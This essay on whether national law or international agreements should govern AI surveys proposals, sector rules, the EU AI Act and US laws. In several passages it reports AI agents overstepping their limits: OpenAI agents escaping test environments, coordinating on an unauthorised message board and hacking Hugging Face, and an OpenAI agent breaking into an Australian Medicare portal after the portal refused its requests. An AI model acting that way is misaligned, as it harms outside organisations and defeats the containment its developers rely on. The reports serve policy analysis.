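"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. It treats inventing a method, building a product on it and the product's widespread adoption as separate stages, the last of which is slow. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model still has to test it, retrain staff, change its procedures and satisfy its regulators. On this view, a sudden jump in what models can do in the laboratory does not produce an equally sudden jump in their effects, so ordinary institutions have time to respond.

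Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that most defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, in email filters, security software and the rules of each industry. If somebody asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't reveal whether the text is for marketing or for stealing passwords, because the difference lies in what the person does with it. An email provider has far more information, since it can see the message arrive in a million inboxes with a suspicious link.

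"AI as Normal Technology" particularly criticizes nonproliferation, its term for attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful models. The knowledge needed to train models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so the restrictions would have to become harsher and more international over time. If a few licensed companies held all the capable models, a failure at one of them could also do more damage. The paper favors resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents whatever model causes them. It also calls for governments to collect much better evidence on how people use AI and how it fails.

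In races between countries, critics of this division expect the harm from unsafe AI to fall mostly on the country that tolerates it. If a state lets careless firms put bad software into its hospitals, more of its own patients will die. If most harm from unsafe AI falls at home in this way, states have a reason to regulate and the externality argument fails.

The argument for relying on downstream defence probably holds for hospitals. It holds less well for cyberattacks, where the attacker, the developer and the victim can be in three different countries. Downstream defence also leaves every country to protect its own banks, hospitals and email accounts against models that somebody else profits from, and the poorest countries will do this worst. But once people have copied an open-weight model, a treaty on its developer does little and countries have to rely mostly on resilience, so the two-tier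 view needs good downstream defences as well.

The United States government reaches a similar conclusion about international bodies for different reasons. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The Council met again in September 2026, this time on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. Kratsios told that meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

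The American argument is partly about responsibility and partly about advantage. According to CNews, the US representative objected to shifting responsibility to international organisations. President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI, and intended to stay there. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that opposition to global rules would help "some major powers" keep their technological superiority through monopoly. Each government has an interest in its position, since UN rules would constrain the leading country more than the countries behind it.

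However, American policy is not only about uses. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", whose developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The United States therefore singles out the most capable models, much as the two-tier view would, but through a voluntary domestic process.

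The United States objects to an international authority over AI, but not to all international cooperation. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, and it has agreed to a dialogue with China on AI. It could still make agreements with governments it chooses to work with.

Events in July 2026 count more against Narayanan and Kapoor's position than against the American one. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. No customer was using the agents, so a law that applied only to uses would have covered little of what happened. A rule about how developers contain their models during tests might have helped.

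The same incident does not show that the rule must be international. Both companies are headquartered in the United States, whose government can regulate them. A defender of national law could treat the escape as an industrial accident and call for stricter domestic safety rules. The harder case for national law came on the day of the Security Council meeting, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia can punish an intrusion under its own law, but it cannot inspect the company's laboratories in California without American help.

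The disagreement about uses and models therefore depends on when the damage occurs. If a model becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to do harm, the country where that person lives can do most of the regulating. But if testing alone can cause serious damage, or one user can hurt people in many countries before anyone reacts, other countries depend mainly on the choices of the state that hosts the developer.

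### Agreement among the states that build advanced models

A treaty among nearly 200 states may be unnecessary if only a few companies can train the models that cause concern. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks international governance of frontier AI can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because training requires huge data centres and chips that very few firms can make.

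Belfield compared the AI supply chain with nuclear materials. Each sensitive item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. He expected the AI supply chain to become more concentrated. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and by 2030 a run ten thousand times larger might be possible. Belfield estimated that such a run would need tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

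The plan has four institutions, and the foundation is domestic law. Companies would first have to notify their government before a very large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps obtain permission. Security rules would tighten at the same time. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and notes that no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a determined state. A regulator could later use independent tests to decide whether to allow a model's release.

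Governments would also look for secret training runs. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip running an undeclared job may fail to respond in time. The auditor learns that the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the company can keep its secrets.

An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. It could grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, running joint evaluations first and trying data centre inspections only much later. Like the atomic agency, it would both spread the technology's benefits and guard against its dangers.

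A Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on countries by barring them from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Enforcement would begin with a registry that gives every such chip an identity number, followed by records of who holds it, random audits and eventually features built into the chip. Finally, the United States and its allies would set up a joint project with companies to carry out frontier training, starting with a pilot and gradually absorbing the separate private efforts.

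Belfield's plan resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues in its first two stages, and it too would affect many countries that build no advanced models. A state that wanted chips for its own data centres would have to accept rules that a small group had written. The plan concentrates power more than it reduces the number of countries with obligations.

Belfield's proposal also depends on national regimes for an agency to certify, and the basis for those regimes has weakened since he wrote. He thought governments had already taken the first steps, but his main American example, the 2023 executive order on reporting large training runs, has since been rescinded. The order of June 2026 relies on voluntary access. Belfield also acknowledges that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for giant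 data centres.

Others support smaller agreements without such a definite plan. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects a "regime complex" for AI, a set of overlapping arrangements with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate policy already works this way, with a UN framework convention, a separate treaty on the ozone layer, a scientific panel, several funds, and coalitions of cities and banks.

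The Carnegie paper gives three reasons to divide AI governance among several institutions. First, scientific assessment, shared access and military restraint are different tasks, and a single institution would struggle to handle them all. Second, membership can vary by issue, with the UN handling matters that concern everyone and a few capable or like-minded states handling others. Third, governments can make progress through non-binding agreements while treaties remain out of reach, as the paper predicted they would for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

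In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, written for the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a related case with the internet as their model. No central body governs the internet. A loose group of organisations sets its technical standards, and data can take another route when one connection fails. Kerry and colleagues want AI governance to have the same redundancy, with several forums trying different approaches so that work continues if one fails. They would still leave much of the response to bias, false content and invasions of privacy to national governments, so their position on narrow AI is close to the two-tier view.

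They concede that the internet is mixed evidence for this method, since engineers had to add security and privacy protections later. That is a serious concession for the most dangerous models. Redundancy works when any one of several routes can do the job, but an attacker needs only one carelessly controlled model, however many forums supervise the others.

Carnegie's own paper warned that overlapping institutions would leave gaps, and that rival powers would choose the forum that suited them or build their own. Those warnings have held up well. By the summer of 2026, 24 parties had signed the American initiative on supply chains and 29 countries had signed up to China's new organisation, while all 193 UN members had a seat in Geneva. Some overlap is harmless because these bodies have different purposes, but the United States and China do not make rules together in either the American or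 the Chinese grouping.

Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies, yet they think limits on military AI have to start with the United States and China, because nothing broader is possible without them. Advanced models present the same difficulty, since the states whose agreement matters most are not the ones most likely to agree. Belfield's joint project begins with American allies and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. If Chinese models are close substitutes for American ones, the earlier phases would give little protection.

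China has shown some interest in a two-power arrangement, despite its public preference for the UN. According to Mehr News, Wang Yi said on the sidelines of the Xiong'an forum that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well together. Yet the cyberspace section of the forum's Vision includes a warning that governance by "small circles" cannot replace global governance. The two statements are compatible if Beijing sees a deal with Washington as a step towards universal rules, but smaller states may reasonably wonder which of the two Beijing puts first.

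Supporters of the two-tier view can argue that a small club will be too lenient. As in the earlier illustration, developer states may have too little at stake to make the deal unless the countries that most need protection take part, or can at least offer something in return. This objection is much weaker if the developer states expect to be the main victims, as they might with attacks on their own power grids or a loss of control inside their own companies.

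A small agreement can include everyone who has to act as long as only two or three states can build such models. If cheaper training raises that number to ten or twenty, the members will have to admit the newcomers or coerce them, and the agreement will start to resemble the broad treaty that its supporters hoped to avoid.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether outsiders should protect people from their own governments. The rest depends on questions of fact, and the answers favour different positions:

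| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can national law control narrow AI? | The case for universal rules rests on human rights alone | A treaty on advanced models would leave many people unprotected |
| Can national law control advanced models? | A new treaty would add little | States need some agreement, whether among a few or among many |
| Do existing international instruments cover what national law misses? | States should join and enforce those | States need new rules or a new institution |

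National law is adequate for narrow AI only if the state can enforce it. Dangerous biological tools need to be assessed separately, because a country that controls their use at home can still be harmed by their misuse elsewhere.

Whether national law is sufficient for advanced models depends on which country is making it. The United States can order an American developer to change how it trains and tests a model. The EU can threaten to close a large market. A small country can usually regulate only the product its residents use, and the developer may withdraw that product rather than change the model. An American official and a Kenyan one could therefore reasonably disagree about whether national law is sufficient, even given the same facts.

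Existing instruments could fill some of the gap, but attendance at a meeting is a poor measure of whether they do. According to Tanner and colleagues, some participants in a Brookings discussion held after the Geneva dialogue saw the dialogue as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to influence the direction of AI governance, while others found it abstract. The dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

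## Whether national law is enough for narrow AI

Three questions help to separate the narrow systems that a state can govern alone from those it cannot:

- Does the harm cross a border?
- Can the state where the harm falls reach somebody who could have prevented it?
- Does an international body already have rules on the matter?

A state needs cooperation from abroad if the harm crosses a border or nobody responsible is within its legal reach. An existing international body may or may not provide that cooperation.

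### Hiring, credit and medical diagnosis

Hiring software mostly harms applicants in the country where they apply, and that country usually has power over the employer. A 1967 U.S. law forbids employers to reject people aged 40 or over because of their age, whatever tool they use. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law, sued iTutorGroup, a group of companies, one of them in Shanghai, that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. The companies settled in 2023 for $365,000.

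A fixed age limit barely counts as AI, but the case shows that a national agency can reach a partly foreign employer. The bias was also easy to catch. One person applied twice, changing only the birth date, and got an interview only with the younger age. A model that had learned from past hiring decisions to prefer younger applicants would be harder to expose, because it might respond to graduation dates or outdated skills, and a single pair of applications would prove little.

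New York City tries to address this by requiring a yearly bias audit of such tools, but enforcement has been poor. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible breaches among the same companies. A treaty would not fix the weak enforcement, since the city already has the power it needs.

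For credit scoring, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice heard the case of a German applicant who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so the rule covers the scoring company as well as the lender. National data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can sue for compensation.

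A diagnostic program that misses a tumour harms the patient whose scan it reads. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, most software that informs a diagnosis needs an independent assessment before sale, and national authorities can order it off the market. A manufacturer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it who shares liability for defective devices, so that injured patients have someone in the EU to claim against.

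These cases fit the two-tier view because the model reaches the person it harms through an employer, a lender or a hospital, which has money, premises or a licence that the state can threaten. This has little to do with how the software works.

### Tools for biological design

AI tools for biology often have no such intermediary. They learn from data on proteins, genes or whole genomes, and help researchers predict what a mutation will do or design a new molecule. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues call them "narrow but highly capable" and warn that they could help with several steps in making a biological weapon. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argues that these tools may be more dangerous than chatbots and will probably need a policy of their own. Governments also mentioned dangerous narrow AI alongside frontier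 models in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023.

The best attempt to measure this risk is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced in 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the researchers built it. They divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, the design of viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) and the automation of experiments. A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The researchers shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities for biology, then chose 57 of these to cover a range of tasks, designs and potential misuses. They assessed each tool's capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results into a score.

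| Result for the 57 tools | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: the index recommends action | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The 57 tools came from 24 countries and the full list from 76. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of 1,107 tools and reports that almost as many appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of the 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the Red tools, 61.5% (eight of 13) were fully open source.

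The researchers picked the 57 tools for their capability and variety, so the results do not mean that 23% of all biological tools are dangerous. A Red score reflects what a tool might enable and does not show that anyone has used it to make a weapon. As Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, outsiders cannot easily check the scores because the index does not name the finalists. Naming them would, however, help anyone looking for a dangerous tool.

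Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, a result that matters more for governance than the number of Red tools. If developers had been restricting access to their most dangerous work, the more dangerous tools should have been harder to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another study, which found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological tools.

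Harm from an engineered pathogen could spread to every country. The injured state might have no power over the person who released it, the developer whose tool helped, or the laboratory that did the physical work. Once people everywhere had copies of the tool, the state could not have it withdrawn either. Zakaria adds that many of these tools need only modest computing power, so the chip export limits that restrain frontier developers often do not affect them. A treaty that covered only models above a high compute threshold would miss them for the same reason, so its drafters would have to cover specialised models some other way.

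National law could most obviously intervene later, when somebody tries to turn a digital design into DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can verify their customers and screen the sequences they request. The United States has imposed new rules on such orders, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire. But a customer refused in one country could try another, or make the DNA on a benchtop machine without an outside company seeing the order. One careful state therefore gains little if others are lax, just as a careful developer of advanced models gains little if its rival is lax.

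The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, but international law leaves a gap in governing the steps that lead to them. Chan and colleagues note that the convention has no verification protocol, and they find no binding system for checking DNA synthesis or access to models. Models are also harder to account for than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone can copy a model file without trace.

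Keeping tools private is a partial answer, because it makes them harder to misuse but leaves governments knowing less about what they can do. NTI's *AIxBio horizon scan spring 2026* (2026) describes a divided field, in which RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool, was released as open source while companies such as Isomorphic Labs gave outsiders no access to their latest models.

RAND is working on a successor to the index. RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page dates the project to June 2026, and *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes it as still in development. The observatory would search the web for new tools, use a language model to sort them, and pass the worrying ones to experts for review. The public would see summaries, while trusted governments would get detailed assessments. Developers could enter a model's characteristics into a calculator and get a risk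 estimate, though this would not certify the model as safe. Such an observatory could warn states sooner, but it would have no power to compel developers.

The boundary between these tools and general-purpose models is also weakening. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience says he expects scientists to send their questions to AI agents, which will run a set of narrow biological tools and explain the results in plain language. The tools take expertise to operate, which now protects against some misuse, but an agent could supply part of that expertise. If the general-purpose model fell under a treaty and the biological tool under national law, neither regulator would be responsible for the combination.

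### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) stresses that this definition depends on what the weapon does, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. Those that do usually use narrow AI, since finding and hitting a target is a small set of tasks.

National law is weakest for autonomous weapons. A government can restrict its own armed forces, but its laws cannot control the weapons another country uses to kill its people. International humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The dispute is whether states also need specific rules for autonomous weapons, because whoever activates one may not know what it will hit, or when.

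States have discussed this for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A group of government experts had also reached consensus on what such an instrument might contain, but left open whether it would be binding. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva for five days in November.

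The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years on autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group may now develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. This is some progress, since earlier work covered only the possible elements of such a text.

The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russia's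 procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were carrying out the existing treaty.

The General Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of a minority, but the parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, but the consensus rule will also apply when the experts report back.

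Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as supporters of a landmine ban did. After the convention produced only limits on mines in 1996, a group of states wrote a complete ban within about a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use even by countries that stayed out, but it would not bind the armed forces most likely to have them.

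### Exported surveillance

Facial recognition and similar tools often cause harm outside the country they come from. In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance technology in at least 75 of the 176 countries he covered. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. The figures are old and include lawful uses such as finding stolen cars.

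If police in the importing country use the software to track journalists there, national law applies to both the police and the journalists. It may not help, though, because the government that would have to enforce it is the one doing the harm. The three questions work badly here because they assume that a state wants to protect its people.

The exporting country can refuse a licence, though most of the people this would protect are foreigners. A 2021 EU regulation lets governments require licences for cyber-surveillance products if the buyer might use them for repression. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on sensitive exports, covers some spyware and interception equipment. But its lists are not legally binding, they leave out most facial recognition, and China is not a member. A government that cannot buy a system from one country can often get it from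 another.

A company can also surveil people in a country without selling anything there. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, collected photographs of Europeans from the internet. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, but Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable. The law was strict enough, but the authority had no local customer, such as an employer or hospital, to hold responsible instead.

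### Vehicles, ships and medical devices

International rules on narrow AI are most developed for products that governments already inspect. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the product's whole life, show that their test methods are credible, and demonstrate that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human. After sale, they must monitor and report on the vehicle's performance, and the vehicle must record safety data.

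The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum adopted the same rules under two agreements with different legal effects. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a vehicle made and approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that agreement and voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The United States and China, which together had about 8,000 private robotaxis in 2025, will therefore continue to approve vehicles separately.

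WAM expected the regulations to take effect within about a month, but the secretary of the working party that proposed them said they would take effect in January 2027. Countries will still regulate much of automated driving through national law. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is basing mandatory national standards on the global text, with more detailed requirements and rules on training and informing users.

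Trade explains these international vehicle rules better than cross-border harm does, since a car crash rarely injures anyone in another country. Manufacturers feared that a vehicle developed for one market would be unacceptable in another, and common tests reduce that risk. A narrow technology whose harm is mostly local therefore has more detailed international rules than the most capable general-purpose models.

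The case for international rules is stronger for ships because an autonomous cargo ship might sail under one country's flag, take instructions from an operator in another and collide with a ferry in the waters of a third. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, the code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July but remains voluntary. Governments planned to start setting up a trial period in December 2026 and to develop a mandatory version from 2028. They expect to adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

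Autonomous ships must still comply with existing binding treaties, including the main convention on safety at sea, so the legal gap until 2032 is only partial. The hardest legal problem is responsibility. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, reports that an earlier IMO review of its treaties found several unresolved issues, including the legal role of a ship's master, the duties of remote operators and liability for decisions made by software. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), the code keeps the master responsible for the ship at all times, even when the master is not on board. An injured state therefore has a person to pursue, but that person may be on another continent. If the ship comes into port, port authorities can at least detain it.

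Medical devices have a looser arrangement. Regulators from the United States, the EU, China, Japan and elsewhere write common guidance through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, and each decides whether to adopt it. The forum's 2014 framework for medical software sorts products by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output affects treatment. A program that diagnoses strokes therefore faces more scrutiny than one that tracks a mild allergy, even if both use the same kind of model. In January 2025 the forum published ten principles for developing medical devices with machine learning. Voluntary guidance of this kind seems sufficient for harm that stays local. It also helps countries with small agencies, because they can use tests and definitions that larger regulators have already worked out.

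### Kind of harm as a better guide than narrowness

All the systems in the table are narrow, but the answers differ widely.

| System | Does the harm cross borders? | Can the injured state reach someone responsible? | International rules in December 2026 | Is national law enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | Rarely | Yes, usually the employer | General rights treaties | Yes, if enforced |
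| Credit scoring | Rarely | Yes, the lender and often the scoring company | General rights treaties | Yes, if enforced |
| Medical diagnosis | Rarely | Yes, the hospital or the maker's local representative | Voluntary technical guidance | Yes, and the guidance helps |
| Automated vehicles | Rarely | Yes, the manufacturer or importer | Detailed technical rules, adopted in June | Yes, with common rules for trade |
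| Autonomous ships | Often | Sometimes, especially in port | Binding general treaties and a voluntary code | No, but a sector regime exists |
| Exported surveillance | The product or the data crosses, the harm often stays local | Often, but the state may be the abuser | Voluntary export controls | No, where the state is the abuser or the company is out of reach |
| Biological design tools | Potentially worldwide | Often not | A weapons ban without verification | No |
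| Autonomous weapons | Often | Rarely | General law of war, specific rules under discussion | No |

A system's narrowness therefore predicts little on its own about whether national law is enough, and the kind of harm is a better predictor. National law works when the harm is local and somebody within the country can prevent it. It fails when people can deliberately inflict harm across borders, and it may also fail when the government is the abuser. These eight examples cannot show how common each situation is, and ordinary business software may well be far more common than weapons or pathogen design.

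The existence of a sector regime is a less reliable guide. Treaties have covered both biological and conventional weapons for decades without closing the gaps. The difference seems to be how much those who comply benefit. A carmaker that follows the UNECE rules can sell in more countries, so it has a reason to want them. An army that accepts limits on autonomous weapons gives up a possible advantage, and gains only if its enemies accept the same limits and keep to them. Developers of open biological tools have little to gain from compliance either, unless funders, journals or customers demand it.

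A plan to leave narrow AI to national law therefore needs exceptions, at least for biological tools and autonomous weapons. Stauffacher's binding core covers biological misuse, but its compute threshold would leave out many of the biological tools that worry specialists.

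## Whether national law is enough for advanced general-purpose models

Some states can do a lot about the most capable general-purpose models without a treaty, so the two-tier view's claim that national law cannot deal with these models is easy to overstate. These are the very few states that host companies able to train such models, and a few others with markets that those companies do not want to lose.

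### Host states and large markets

If every state with a leading developer regulated well, people everywhere would benefit even if their governments signed no treaty. A handful of national regulators would be enough to oversee Belfield's five to ten companies. Host states also have selfish reasons to regulate, since a developer's models can harm companies in its own country. The best-known victim of OpenAI's escaped agents was Hugging Face, another American company.

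A state with a large market can influence companies it does not host. A developer trains a leading model once and sells access to it in many countries, so some precautions, such as guarding the weights against theft or containing the model during tests, protect people in every country if the developer takes them at all. If the EU makes such a precaution a condition of selling there, Australians benefit too.

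Other precautions are easy to confine to one market, because a company can set its chatbot to refuse a request from Berlin and answer the same request from São Paulo. A company can also keep a product out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-capable Llama models from the EU, citing uncertainty about European rules, and offered them elsewhere. Market power therefore works best on training and security, and only while the market is worth more to the company than the cost of compliance.

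### The EU AI Act and foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it. All providers must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

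Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

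These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's AI Office usually starts by requesting information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission can also demand that a company reduce a risk and, in an extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it.

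Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Losing the whole EU market would probably cost it more.

By early December 2026, the only action the Commission had publicly confirmed was sending requests for information. It sent the first in late August, less than a month after its powers began. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety and security or about copyright. Mondaq gives the same number for the copyright requests alone, and says those went to companies that had not published summaries of their training content. The figure of 30 is therefore not a reliable measure of how many companies the Commission has questioned about safety. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site,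 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Some outlets called this an investigation, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was still planning to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said on the record that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates those replies to 24 November.

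Any proceedings would have to settle whether the Act covers a model that escapes before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that it does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which reports these remarks, predicts that this broad reading will lead to litigation.

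Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. This support is strongest if the escaped model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in Europe. The Commission would have very little legal basis for acting against a developer that tested a new model in California and had never sold anything in the EU.

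Politics also limits what national law can do. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension. The EU is large enough to absorb some retaliation, but most countries that might copy its law are not.

### American state laws and the White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate them as their home jurisdiction. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, which matters because a model can do damage before it is released.

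New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law gives regulators a power as strong as the Commission's power to withdraw a model, and the fines are small compared with a leading developer's revenue. The state laws may not last in their present form, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

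The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as the early access to models that developers may offer under the executive order of June 2026. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An external auditor might find problems that a company would otherwise miss, but the accord has no legal force, so nobody can fine a company for ignoring them.

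| | Binding? | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Yes, from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | No | No legal deadline | None |

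California's reporting duty covers only the most serious events, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It probably would not cover an agent that breaks into a foreign computer and reads some statistics. When the duty applies, the report goes to a California agency, and the law does not require anyone to tell the country where the damage occurred.

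### The OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had got into other organisations' computers during tests, but the public record does not always show whether these intrusions crossed a national border. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly left the models connected to the real internet. The European Commission asked Anthropic and another developer whether any of the affected organisations were in the EU, which suggests that European officials did not know.

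The Australian case is clearer. In June 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent with fewer safeguards than its public models to research public spending on medicine. The agent requested information from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent broke in.

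The OpenAI agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the effect "relatively minor" but the incident very serious.

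Marles also said that the agent had used three other government websites only as a member of the public might. But according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), documents that the government later tabled in parliament show that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

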